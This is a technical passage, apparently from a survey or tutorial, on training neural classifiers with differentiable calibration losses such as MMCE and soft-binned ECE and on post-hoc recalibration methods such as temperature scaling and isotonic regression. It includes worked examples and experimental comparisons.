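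Another jump occurs when the event is the model's own answer being right, because that answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.44 and a wrong class has 0.45. Moving slightly more than 0.005 of probability from the wrong class to the true one makes the answer right and barely changes the confidence. The outcome changes from 0 to 1, but the gradient gives no advance indication of this change. A yes-or-no event such as rain does not have this problem, because its outcome does not depend on the reported probability.

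Some researchers have trained on binned ECE anyway. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) describes using it to fit a linear recalibration function. Using it naively destabilized training, so the researchers had to add more regularization. *h-calibration* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced log loss with binned ECE in an existing recalibration method for two image classifiers. Neither classifier's ECE improved significantly on test data. On training data, it fell for one classifier and stayed high for the other. Both papers tested recalibration functions rather than whole networks, so they provide limited evidence about training from scratch.

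### MMCE

MMCE replaces bins with a kernel, a function k(r, r′) that measures how close two reports are. Every suitable kernel corresponds to a way of turning each report r into a vector φ(r), possibly with infinitely many entries, so that the inner product of φ(r) and φ(r′) is k(r, r′). Kumar and colleagues define

MMCE = ‖average of (y − r) φ(r)‖,

where the bars denote the length of the vector. Because the squared length of a sum is the sum of the inner products of all its pairs, a batch of m cases has

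MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − rᵢ)(yⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ).

This formula never requires φ itself. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues used the Laplacian kernel with a width of 0.4,

k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′| / 0.4).

The kernel equals 1 for identical reports, 0.78 for reports 0.1 apart and 0.17 for reports 0.7 apart. At nearby reports, errors of the same sign therefore reinforce each other and errors of opposite sign cancel, while errors at distant reports interact little. Kumar and colleagues prove that MMCE is at most the exact ECE when the kernel never exceeds 1.

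The gradient of the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) passes through the reported confidences, which appear in both the error terms and the kernel. It does not pass through the choice of top answer, so each training step treats whether that answer is correct as fixed. MMCE removes the jumps that occur when a confidence moves between bins, but it still jumps when the top answer changes.

Changing one report affects MMCE in two ways. It changes that case's own error, and minimizing MMCE through this error usually moves the report toward the frequency observed among nearby cases. It also changes the report's distance from the others. MMCE falls when reports with errors of opposite sign move closer together, so minimizing it can pull different groups toward a shared report.

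In the two-group example, if a predictor moves its reports of 0.9 and 0.2 toward 0.55, its population MMCE rises from zero to about 0.11, then falls smoothly back to zero, without the sudden drop seen in exact ECE. It peaks when the reports are about 0.2 apart. Once they are closer than that, gradient descent on MMCE alone would merge them.

Kumar and colleagues give a different reason for comparing pairs. Suppose one answer in a batch is wrong with a confidence of 0.99, and the rest are right with confidences close to 1. Pairing the wrong answer with the right ones pushes the right answers' confidence down, whereas log loss keeps pushing it toward 1. If every answer in the training data is right, nothing pushes confidence down, and MMCE and log loss are both lowest at a confidence of 1.

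Wrong answers are usually rarer in training data than in new data. Kumar and colleagues therefore use a second version of MMCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. If n of the m answers are right,

weighted MMCE² = Σ (1 − rᵢ)(1 − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ) / n², over pairs of right answers,

+ Σ rᵢ rⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (m − n)², over pairs of wrong answers,

− 2 Σ (1 − rᵢ) rⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (n(m − n)), over right answers i and wrong answers j.

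(The sentence that introduces the weights in their paper swaps m and n, but the formula is correct.)

The reweighting changes which reports have an error of zero. In the two-group example, the honest reports have a weighted MMCE of 0.040 even in the population. Reports of 0.88 and 0.17 have a weighted MMCE of zero, as does a constant report of 0.5. A constant report of 0.55, the base rate, has 0.10. The shift is larger for an accurate model. If the model answers 95% of the training cases correctly, the weighted error is zero only if a group of cases with that same accuracy has reports of 0.5. This shift may offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting, but the weighted error no longer measures calibration on the training data.

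### Soft-binned ECE

Karandikar and colleagues keep the bins but let each report belong partly to all of them. If ξⱼ is the centre of bin j, the share of a report r that belongs to that bin is

uⱼ(r) = exp(−(r − ξⱼ)² / T) / Σₗ exp(−(r − ξₗ)² / T).

The shares add up to 1. The size of a bin, Sⱼ, is the sum of the shares in it, and its mean report and frequency are averages weighted by those shares. For N cases,

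soft-binned ECE = (Σⱼ (Sⱼ/N) |frequencyⱼ − mean reportⱼ|^p)^(1/p),

and p = 1 gives the soft counterpart of ordinary ECE.

The temperature T sets how far the bins overlap. With 15 bins and T = 0.0001, only reports within about 0.003 of an edge are noticeably split between bins. The measure is then almost the same as ordinary ECE and has almost the same defect, since the shares barely change anywhere else. With T = 0.01, a report of 0.5 has 38% of its weight in the middle bin, 24% in each neighbouring bin and 6% in each of the next two. Every report now has a useful gradient, but errors of opposite sign can cancel over a wider range. At a very high temperature, each report belongs equally to every bin, and the measure reduces to the gap between the average report and the overall frequency.

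There is also a label-binned version, which compares each separate report, instead of the bin's mean report, with the bin's frequency:

((1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ uⱼ(rᵢ) |frequencyⱼ − rᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

This is the version that Karandikar and colleagues add to the training loss. It penalizes any spread of reports within a bin, even if all of them are correct. In the even-spread example, with 15 bins, a temperature of 0.01 and p = 2, the honest predictor has an error of about 0.07 even with unlimited data, while a predictor that always reports 0.5 has an error of zero. The two have equal ordinary ECE in the population, so this version adds a reward for pooling. Lower temperatures reduce the honest predictor's error, to about 0.02 in the limit of hard bins.

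### Differentiable ECE

Neither MMCE nor soft-binned ECE passes a gradient through the rightness of the answer. Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, address this with a soft ranking of the classes. The rank of the true class is 1 plus the number of classes with a higher raw score. They replace each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and make it steep by using a scaling factor of 100. The soft accuracy of an answer is then

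max(0, 2 − rank of the true class).

If the true class scores clearly higher than every other class, its rank is 1 and the accuracy is 1. If one other class scores clearly higher, the true class has rank 2 and the accuracy is 0. A two-way tie for first place gives it a rank of 1.5 and an accuracy of 0.5, and a small change in the scores then moves the accuracy smoothly up or down.

Differentiable ECE, or DECE, combines this accuracy with soft bins, 15 of them in the experiments. (The paper's formula for DECE still shows the hard yes-or-no accuracy, although the text replaces it.) DECE computes a report's share in each bin by applying a softmax to linear functions of the report. A softmax turns a set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Bohdal and colleagues argue that soft-binned ECE is inaccurate in its outermost bins because it relies on bin centres, and that DECE avoids this.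 But the two methods are more similar than this suggests, because soft-binned ECE's shares are also a softmax of linear functions of the report. Expanding the square in the formula for uⱼ leaves an r² term that is the same for every bin and cancels.

A more important difference is that Bohdal and colleagues use DECE to tune a setting of the training process, mainly label smoothing. They expected little benefit from adding it to the loss on the training data, where calibration is usually good already. If the true class has smoothing coefficient ω and there are K classes, label smoothing changes the training target for the true class from 1 to 1 − ω + ω/K, and the targets for the others from 0 to ω/K. With ten classes and ω = 0.05, the targets are 0.955 and 0.005.

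In each round of training, the network first takes a step that lowers its log loss on smoothed training labels. The program then measures the updated network's DECE on held-out cases with unsmoothed labels, traces the effect of ω on that DECE back through the step, and adjusts ω to lower the DECE. On the CIFAR image datasets, the experiments used 80% of the original training data to train the network, 10% to tune ω, and 10% to select the final model.

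There can be one coefficient for all classes or one for each. Either way, DECE is used to adjust far fewer numbers than the network has parameters, and log loss still determines how the network fits the cases. This leaves much less room to lower DECE by pooling than if DECE were used to adjust every report directly.

### Expected squared difference and distribution matching

The kernel width, the number of bins and the temperature all need tuning. *ESD* (Yoon, Tee and colleagues, 2023) removes these settings by using running totals. For a cut-off α, let d(α) be the average error y − r over all cases, counting the error as zero wherever the report is above α. A predictor is calibrated exactly when d(α) is zero at every cut-off. Expected squared difference (ESD) averages d(α)² using the model's own reports as the cut-offs. ATB, the truthful measure described earlier, uses similar totals but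 spreads its cut-offs evenly from 0 to 1.

Comparing a report with a cut-off is still a step function, so the gradient reaches the reports only through their errors. To estimate ESD on a batch, Yoon and colleagues compute d for each case from the other cases, square it and subtract an estimate of the sampling noise. This subtraction makes the ESD estimate right on average, but the estimate can be negative on a single batch.

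*Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) generalizes the kernel approach. If we draw an artificial outcome from each forecast and the forecasts are calibrated, the artificial and real outcomes have the same distribution among cases with the same forecast. The paper's measure uses a kernel to compare the two distributions, and MMCE is the special case for the confidence in the top answer. The same method works for continuous quantities. If the kernel is built from the losses of a particular decision, the measure responds only to errors that affect that decision.

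They can also compare outcomes among cases that share something other than a forecast, which can detect pooling. In the two-group example, comparing outcomes within each group shows that always reporting 0.55 is wrong by 0.35 in both. If the comparison conditions on everything the predictor can see, only the true probabilities have zero error. This comparison is difficult because a dataset often contains each exact input only once.

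### One batch of 20

Suppose a training batch contains ten questions from each group of the two-group example. The honest predictor reports 0.9 for the first ten and 0.2 for the others. It gets eight of the first ten right and three of the others. The errors in the first group add up to 8 − 9 = −1, and those in the second to 3 − 2 = +1. The kernel for reports of 0.9 and 0.2 is exp(−0.7/0.4) = 0.174, so

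MMCE² = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.174) / 400 = 0.0041,

and MMCE is about 0.064. If the predictor had reported 0.55 for all 20 questions, the reports would have added up to 11. There were 11 right answers, so its MMCE would have been 0.

| Measure on this batch | Honest (0.9 and 0.2) | Constant 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.100 | 0 |
| Soft-binned ECE (15 bins, temperature 0.01) | 0.100 | 0 |
| MMCE | 0.064 | 0 |
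| Weighted MMCE | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| ESD, corrected for noise | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Brier score | 0.195 | 0.2475 |
| Log loss | 0.592 | 0.688 |

The constant reports score better than the honest ones on every calibration measure in the table, but worse on the Brier score and log loss. This is only one batch, though, and its two groups happened to miss their expected numbers of right answers in opposite directions. Let X and Y be the numbers of right answers above expectation in the first and second groups, here −1 and +1. The squared MMCE, multiplied by 400, is X² + Y² + 0.35XY for the honest predictor and (X + Y)² = X² + Y² + 2XY for the constant one. The constant predictor therefore has the lower MMCE when X and Y have opposite signs, and the honest predictor does when they have the same sign. Among all batches with ten questions from each group, the constant predictor has the lower MMCE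 in 22%, the honest one does in 21%, and they tie in the rest.

### The average over batches

The near-balance reflects a general property of squared MMCE. Suppose the outcomes are independent and case i has true probability pᵢ. For two different cases, the expected product of the errors is (pᵢ − rᵢ)(pⱼ − rⱼ). For a case paired with itself, it is (pᵢ − rᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the kernel is 1 because the distance is zero. Adding these up gives

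expected MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − rᵢ)(pⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The double sum, with its factor of 1/m², is the squared length of a vector, so it is never negative, and it is zero if every report is the true probability. The other term does not depend on the reports, so no reports have a lower expected squared MMCE than honest ones. Hartline and colleagues use the same additivity of variances to prove that ATB is truthful.

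With ten questions from each group, the honest and constant predictors both have an expected squared MMCE of 0.00625, so the honest predictor's 0.0041 in the example was better than its average.

In training, batches are usually random samples, so the mix of questions varies. The average over such batches is

expected MMCE² = Brier score / m + (1 − 1/m) × population MMCE².

The population MMCE is zero for both predictors. On batches of 128, the size Kumar and colleagues mostly used, the Brier term is 0.0010 for the honest predictor and 0.0019 for the constant one. The unweighted square therefore slightly favours honesty over pooling on random batches. It can still favour pooling over a small miscalibration, because reports of 0.95 and 0.25 have an expected value of 0.0025.

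This argument does not automatically carry over to the losses used in practice. Kumar and colleagues add MMCE to the loss, not its square, so the expected penalty depends on how much the square varies as well as on its average. In batches with ten questions from each group, the expected MMCE is about 0.068 for the honest predictor and 0.061 for the constant one, although their expected squares are equal. Random batches do not always give the honest predictor the lower expected MMCE. If half the questions had a true probability of 0.6 and half 0.4, random batches of 100 would give expected squares of 0.0024 for honest reports and 0.0025 for a constant 0.5, but the expected MMCE would be about 0.042 for honest reports and 0.040 for the constant.

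The argument also fails for weighted MMCE. Its weights depend on how many answers were correct, so they are no longer independent of the errors. As a result, honest reports do not bring weighted MMCE to zero, even in the population.

Correcting for sampling noise removes the honest predictor's advantage in a different way. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) studies a broader family of kernel measures that includes MMCE. It gives both the formula over all pairs and unbiased versions that leave out the pairing of each case with itself. Marx and colleagues train with an unbiased version, and the correction in ESD serves the same purpose. On random batches, an unbiased estimate averages to the population value, which is zero for every calibrated predictor. The honest and constant predictors then score the same on average, because the Brier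 term that separated them came from the self-pairs.

All of these averages assume that the reports do not depend on the outcomes in the batch. A network that has already trained on the same cases may have memorized their answers, in which case its calibration error on them is a poor guide to its calibration on new questions.

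## Why the calibration term is trained together with log loss

The papers that introduced MMCE and soft-binned ECE do not train networks on calibration error alone. Kumar and colleagues minimize

log loss + λ × calibration error,

where the weight λ is a positive number that sets how much the calibration error counts. Marx and colleagues use the same form with their squared kernel measure, and Karandikar and colleagues also try other losses in place of log loss.

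### What each part contributes

The calibration term alone does not reward a network for distinguishing between cases, because always predicting the base rate already brings the term to zero. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this just before they introduce the joint objective.

Log loss rewards the network for distinguishing the two groups, which the calibration term does not. Suppose a network in the two-group example reports 0.55 for every question. Raising its report by 0.01 for the first group and lowering it by 0.01 for the second reduces the log loss by about 0.014.

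With unlimited data, expected log loss is lowest only at the true probabilities, where the calibration error is also at its minimum, zero. For any positive λ, the sum is therefore lowest only at the true probabilities.

Adding a calibration term to log loss keeps the best reports at the truth only if the term is zero there. Weighted MMCE doesn't meet this condition, since in the two-group example it is zero at reports of 0.88 and 0.17 instead. Log loss is flat at its minimum, so giving weighted MMCE even a small weight moves the best reports away from the truth. In this example, moving all the way to 0.88 and 0.17 raises the log loss by only 0.0025.

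Gradient descent may also fail to reach the minimum. With unsquared MMCE and λ = 1, the constant report of 0.55 is a local minimum in the two-group example. Moving the two reports 0.04 apart lowers the log loss by 0.027 but raises the MMCE by 0.072. The sum doesn't fall below its starting value until the reports are about 0.18 apart. Squaring the MMCE removes this local minimum for any λ below about 4.6, because the squared term rises much more slowly at first. This calculation leaves out the noise in real training, which may move a network out of such a minimum.

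### Why a proper loss needs help

Log loss is lowest, on average over a case's possible outcomes, when the model predicts their true probabilities. But a training set usually contains each input only once, with a single outcome, so the training loss is lowest when the model gives that outcome a probability of 1. A small model can't do this for every case because it has to give similar cases similar probabilities, which end up close to how often each outcome occurs among them. A large network can fit each case separately, so it can get close to the minimum.

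According to Wang's survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), once a network has minimized its classification error on the training data, further training lowers the training log loss mainly by pushing the probabilities toward 0 and 1. Log loss on new data starts to rise, and the network becomes overconfident.

Log loss can rise without any change in the model's answers. If the model has a 0.9 chance of getting a question right, reporting 0.9 gives an expected log loss of 0.325. Reporting 0.99 raises it to 0.470, and reporting 0.999 raises it to 0.692, almost the same as reporting 0.5. On three text datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that test log loss rose more during training when they trained on log loss alone than when they added MMCE.

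The calibration term counters this by lowering the confidence of right answers in batches that also contain confident wrong ones. It stops helping once every training answer is right, because MMCE and log loss are then both lowest at a confidence of 1. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for calibration in general. Once a network separates the classes in its training data, it has to be very confident to stay calibrated there, and this can make it overconfident on new data.

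One remedy is to compute the calibration term on cases the log loss does not use. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, describes splitting the training data into two parts, one for each term. When a network has memorized the training set, Karandikar and colleagues use a procedure they call interleaved training. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) makes recalibration part of training by nesting one optimization problem inside another.

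### When the weight is too high

The truth may be out of reach because the network is too small, too strongly regularized or not yet fully trained. The value of λ then matters. Suppose a network in the two-group example can give only two sets of reports. It can report 0.95 and 0.25, with a log loss of 0.427 and an ECE of 0.05, or it can always report 0.55, with a log loss of 0.688 and an ECE of 0. The sum is lower for the constant when

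0.688 < 0.427 + 0.05λ,

which means when λ is above about 5.2. Beyond that weight, the objective favours reports that no longer separate easy questions from hard ones, in order to remove an error of 0.05.

The threshold depends on the calibration term.

| Calibration term | Value for reports of 0.95 and 0.25 | Constant favoured when λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 5.2 |
| MMCE | 0.038 | 6.8 |
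| Squared MMCE | 0.0015 | 178 |

A weight that is safe in one paper may therefore be far too high in another. The threshold also depends on how much information the model has about the questions. If half the questions had a true probability of 0.6 and half 0.4, and the model reported 0.65 and 0.45, its ECE would again be 0.05. Its log loss would be only 0.015 better than that of a constant 0.5, so any λ above about 0.3 would favour the constant. A given λ is thus most likely to favour pooling on hard questions, where the model has little information to lose.

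Researchers usually set the weight λ by trial. Kumar and colleagues used cross-validation, training with several weights and comparing the results on held-out data. They found that ECE changed gradually with the weight and that accuracy hardly changed. Karandikar and colleagues tuned the weight and several other settings one after another. Of the runs within 1% of the best accuracy, they used those with the lowest ECE for their main results. *h-calibration* lists such weights among the settings that are hard to determine from theory or experience.

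Log loss or the Brier score on held-out data is a better guide for choosing λ, the weight on the calibration term, than accuracy and ECE together, because it penalizes lost resolution as well as miscalibration. A network that gave every answer the same confidence could score well on both accuracy and ECE. The joint loss is also unsuitable for choosing λ, because lowering λ always lowers the loss of a given miscalibrated network.

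### The MMCE experiments of 2018

Kumar and colleagues tested the joint objective on eleven combinations of dataset and network, covering images, text and recordings from phone sensors. They started from published models, kept their original regularization, and trained each with and without the weighted version of MMCE. They measured ECE with 20 bins. The table shows results for six of the eleven combinations, in percent.

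| Dataset and network | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, with MMCE | ECE, log loss | ECE, with MMCE | ECE, log loss then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 74.2 | 73.9 | 16.5 | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| IMDB reviews, attention network | 86.8 | 86.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
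| Movie-review sentences, tree LSTM | 88.6 | 88.7 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Phone sensors, LSTM | 89.4 | 90.3 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

Adding MMCE lowered ECE in all eleven combinations, usually with little change in accuracy. But applying temperature scaling to the ordinary model after training gave a lower ECE than MMCE in seven of the ten combinations where Kumar and colleagues report both. MMCE's clearest advantage was on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of news articles, where temperature scaling overcorrected and left the model underconfident.

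The proper scores are better evidence for the method. Kumar and colleagues report log loss and Brier score on test data for nine combinations, and adding MMCE lowered both in all nine. Pooling would have raised both scores, so it can't explain the lower ECE. MMCE also had a lower log loss than temperature scaling in six of the nine combinations, the same in two and a higher log loss in one.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, the model trained with MMCE gave 72% of its answers a confidence above 99%, and 99.7% of those answers were right. After temperature scaling, the ordinary model gave only 40% of its answers a confidence that high, and 99.6% of those were right. A user who acts only on near-certain answers could therefore act much more often with the MMCE model. Using a single cut-off can exaggerate the difference, though, because temperature scaling may have left many answers just below 99%.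 On 20 Newsgroups, the MMCE model gave 45% of its answers a confidence above 99%, but only 96.3% of those were right, so it was still overconfident.

Most of the gain came from the weighted version of MMCE. The unweighted version reduced ECE only from 4.6% to 4.1% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and from 16.5% to 15.8% on 20 Newsgroups. So the improvement seems to come more from the reweighting, which lowers the confidence of an accurate network, than from calibration on the training data.

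Other terms gave mixed results. An entropy penalty, which discourages confident reports without measuring calibration, reached an ECE of 2.3% on 20 Newsgroups, well below MMCE's 6.5%, but it did worse than MMCE in five of the seven combinations where Kumar and colleagues compared the two. Another calibration term, based on a smoothed estimate of accuracy at each confidence, raised the ECE on 20 Newsgroups to 18.8%. The tables have no error bars, so the small differences may be noise.

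### Soft-binned ECE and later tests

Karandikar and colleagues trained each of their networks ten times and measured ECE with squared gaps and bins of equal size. Their figures are not comparable with those from 2018. The cleanest test of soft-binned ECE is on ImageNet, where they added it to log loss.

| Training loss, ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
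| Log loss | 75.8 | 3.81 | 2.17 |
| Log loss + MMCE | 75.2 | 3.12 | 2.18 |
| Log loss + soft-binned ECE | 74.7 | 3.11 | 1.92 |
| Log loss + S-AvUC | 75.6 | 2.26 | 2.02 |

S-AvUC penalizes a network for being uncertain when it is right and certain when it is wrong. Unlike ECE, it therefore rewards the network for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Training with soft-binned ECE lowered the ECE by 0.70 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Temperature scaling lowered the ordinary network's ECE by 1.64 points without reducing accuracy. After temperature scaling of both networks, the one trained with soft-binned ECE had an ECE 0.25 points lower than the ordinary network's.

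Their abstract reports a much larger gain, an 82% cut in ECE on CIFAR-100, from 9.10% to 1.57%. That result comes from training with S-AvUC and focal loss, a variant of log loss that gives less weight to cases the network already predicts well. Focal loss alone lowered the ECE to 4.66%, and adding soft-binned ECE lowered it to 2.30%.

Focal loss is not proper, so the argument that the true probabilities minimize both terms doesn't apply when a calibration term is combined with it. For yes-or-no events, with an exponent of 1, the report that minimizes focal loss when the true probability is 0.9 is only about 0.77. Karandikar and colleagues found that networks trained on focal loss alone were underconfident, and that adding their calibration terms corrected this. But their main results table gives only accuracy and ECE, so it doesn't show whether the networks lost resolution.

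Training for calibration had a clearer advantage on data unlike the training data. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR images, methods that train for calibration had lower ECE than log loss followed by temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on clean images can be wrong for corrupted ones. Focal loss and MMCE did best on the corrupted CIFAR images, and S-AvUC did best on shifted versions of ImageNet.

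Marx and colleagues tested MMCE on five tabular datasets, including medical and commercial data, using 50 random seeds for each. MMCE lowered ECE on four datasets and raised it on the fifth, a census dataset, from 0.186 to 0.191. ECE fell most on a dataset of 569 breast-cancer cases, from 0.194 to 0.060.

Overfitting does not explain that improvement, because the network trained on log loss alone was underconfident. It was right 95% of the time, but its reports had an average entropy of 0.45, while a calibrated yes-or-no predictor with that accuracy can have an average entropy of at most 0.19. A calibration term can thus also help when log loss leaves a network underconfident. Marx and colleagues still recommend recalibrating after training, since a low calibration error in training does not guarantee one on new data.

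More recent comparisons are less favourable to training-time terms. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) tests MDCA, a term that compares each class's average predicted probability in a batch with its frequency in that batch. On ImageNet, MDCA barely changed the ECE of a ResNet-50, from 3.65% to 3.58%, and nearly doubled that of a vision transformer, from 5.62% to 10.79%. On sketches of the same kinds of object, it lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 22.32% to 1.06% and the transformer's from 16.57% to 9.25%. The paper's own recalibration method had an ECE below 1% in all four tests.

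In medical image segmentation, where a network labels each pixel of a scan, *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes two calibration terms for training. Both improved calibration compared with log loss alone, but temperature scaling did about as well as the stronger term and left the segmentation unchanged. This result is somewhat more credible because it weakens the paper's case for its own training terms. According to the paper, those terms need no separate calibration data, which matters when scans are scarce.

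The survey in *h-calibration* cites a dozen papers with negative reports on training-time methods and says that such methods often reduce accuracy. The paper also proposes its own recalibration method, so the survey may not be impartial.

A low ECE straight after training is weak evidence that a calibration term is worth adding if a recalibration step that takes little compute would have lowered ECE as much. It is fairer to compare networks after recalibrating all of them. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) takes this approach. It tunes log loss and six training-time methods under one protocol and applies five recalibration methods to each training-time method.

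### Training for resolution first

Berta and colleagues propose choosing a model without regard to its calibration, then calibrating it afterwards. They prove that a predictor's refinement term, which is its log loss minus the calibration term, equals the lowest log loss achievable by applying a function to its predicted probabilities.

In the earlier calculation, a weight above 5.2 on the calibration term favours the predictor that always reports 0.55 over the one that reports 0.95 and 0.25. Relabelling can correct the second predictor's miscalibrated reports, but it cannot recover the two groups from a constant 0.55.

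Berta and colleagues also show that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different times during training. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, refinement kept improving after calibration had begun to get worse. Researchers usually keep the version of the network with the lowest log loss on held-out data, which is a compromise between the two minimums. Berta and colleagues instead fit a temperature after every pass through the training data, keep the version with the lowest held-out log loss after that adjustment, and then recalibrate it.

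They tried this with two image networks on three datasets, training each network ten times per dataset. The method generally gave a lower log loss on test data than ordinary stopping followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but results on smaller datasets were noisier.

Logistic regression on two bell-shaped classes centred on opposite points helps explain the result. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the model separates the classes, and its length determines how confident the model is. Training does not guarantee that the length suits the direction. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this model it removes the calibration error completely without affecting refinement.

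The case against adding a calibration term to log loss is indirect. If recalibration can fix calibration later, the added term targets the part of the loss that can be repaired anyway and may make the rest worse. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Deng-Bao Wang and colleagues that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. Berta and colleagues' own experiments compare ways of choosing among versions of a model, not losses with and without a calibration term.

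Some earlier results suggest otherwise. Karandikar and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, networks trained with MMCE still had a lower ECE on CIFAR-100 than those trained on log loss alone (4.06% against 5.36%), although the MMCE networks were 1.5 points less accurate. In most of the 2018 tests, training with MMCE also gave a lower log loss than temperature scaling did. A calibration term may therefore limit overfitting in ways that a single temperature cannot.

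Berta and colleagues suggest using their estimate of refinement to tune other settings, which could include λ, the weight on the calibration term. A researcher would train networks with several values of λ, including zero, fit a temperature to each network, and compare their log loss on held-out data. If λ = 0 does as well as any other value, training with the calibration term has not improved log loss beyond what recalibration achieves alone.

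## Recalibrating a trained model and the information binning discards

Recalibration corrects a trained model's reported probabilities without changing the model. The analyst sets aside labelled cases that the model did not train on, chooses a family of functions, finds the one that best fits those cases, and checks the corrected probabilities on fresh cases. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, note that the fitting set typically has only hundreds to a few thousand cases, and that the functions usually have one or a few parameters.

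The check needs fresh cases because some methods always appear perfectly calibrated on the cases used to fit them. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every report in a bin with the frequency of the event in that bin, so its ECE on those cases is zero for any number of bins.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

In histogram binning, the analyst sorts the held-out cases by report and divides them into bins, often with equal numbers of cases. If the event happened in 80 of the 100 cases with reports from 0.90 to 0.94, every future report in that range becomes 0.80, so different reports become tied. Binning can also reverse the order of reports. If the event happened in 78 of the 100 cases in the next bin up, reports just above 0.94 become 0.78, below the 0.80 given to the lower bin.

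Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, so it can create ties but cannot reverse the order of the reports. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with each case as its own group, ordered by report. Whenever a group has a higher event frequency than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two. If the outcomes in order of report are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the third and fourth, and the new reports are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes the method as a flexible form of histogram binning in which the data determine the bins. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it is more prone to overfitting.

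Both methods can report exactly 0 or 1. If the true frequency of the event in a bin is 0.95, ten held-out cases have a 60% chance of all being events. The new report is then 1, and a single later miss makes the average log loss infinite. Isotonic regression reports 0 at the bottom whenever the lowest-ranked case is a non-event, and 1 at the top whenever the highest-ranked case is an event. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to each group, which turns ten out of ten into 11/12.

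When a classifier has several possible answers, these methods can also change its top answer. Analysts often fit a separate function for each class. If the function for cats turns 0.45 into 0.38 and the one for dogs turns 0.42 into 0.44, the classifier switches from cat to dog. Accuracy can therefore fall after recalibration, as it did for both methods in Chidambaram and Ge's ImageNet test. Recalibrating only the confidence in the top answer avoids this problem.

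### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. A common version works on the log-odds of the report, ln(r/(1 − r)):

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

A slope a between 0 and 1 makes the reports less extreme, and the intercept b shifts them all up or down. One fit in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) has a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45, which changes reports of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.39, 0.52 and 0.67.

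Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for all the classes by a single parameter, T, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the chosen answer does too. For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no intercept.

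The next table summarizes these properties. The first three answer columns apply to a yes-or-no event. The last applies to a classifier with several classes, where every method except temperature scaling treats each class separately.

| Method | Can reverse reports | Creates ties | Can report 0 or 1 | Can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Isotonic regression | no | yes | yes | yes |
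| Platt scaling, positive slope | no | no | no | yes |
| Temperature scaling | no | no | no | no |

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can still change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, and another has 0.65 for one class and 0.05 for each of seven others. At T = 2, the first case's confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.55 and the second's from 0.65 to 0.34. The other methods, when applied to the top confidence, use only that number, so they cannot take into account how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes.

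### The resolution lost inside bins

When a bin contains cases with different true probabilities, binning gives them all the bin's average, q, even with unlimited data. For a case with true probability p, this raises the expected Brier score by (p − q)² over reporting p, so the average increase in the bin is the variance of the true probabilities there. The new reports are calibrated, so the whole increase comes from lost resolution.

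Now take a model that ranks the cases in the even-spread example correctly, whatever reports it gives them. With B equal-sized bins, the true probabilities in each bin span a range of 1/B. Values spread evenly over a range of width w have variance w²/12, so

lost resolution = 1/(12B²).

Two bins lose 1/48, which is the drop from 1/12 to 1/16 in the earlier example with reports of 0.25 and 0.75.

With only n held-out cases, the analyst also has to estimate each bin's frequency from n/B of them. The expected squared error of that estimate is q(1 − q)B/n. Because q(1 − q) averages about 1/6 over the bins, the noise adds about B/(6n) to the Brier score. The total excess is therefore about

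1/(12B²) + B/(6n).

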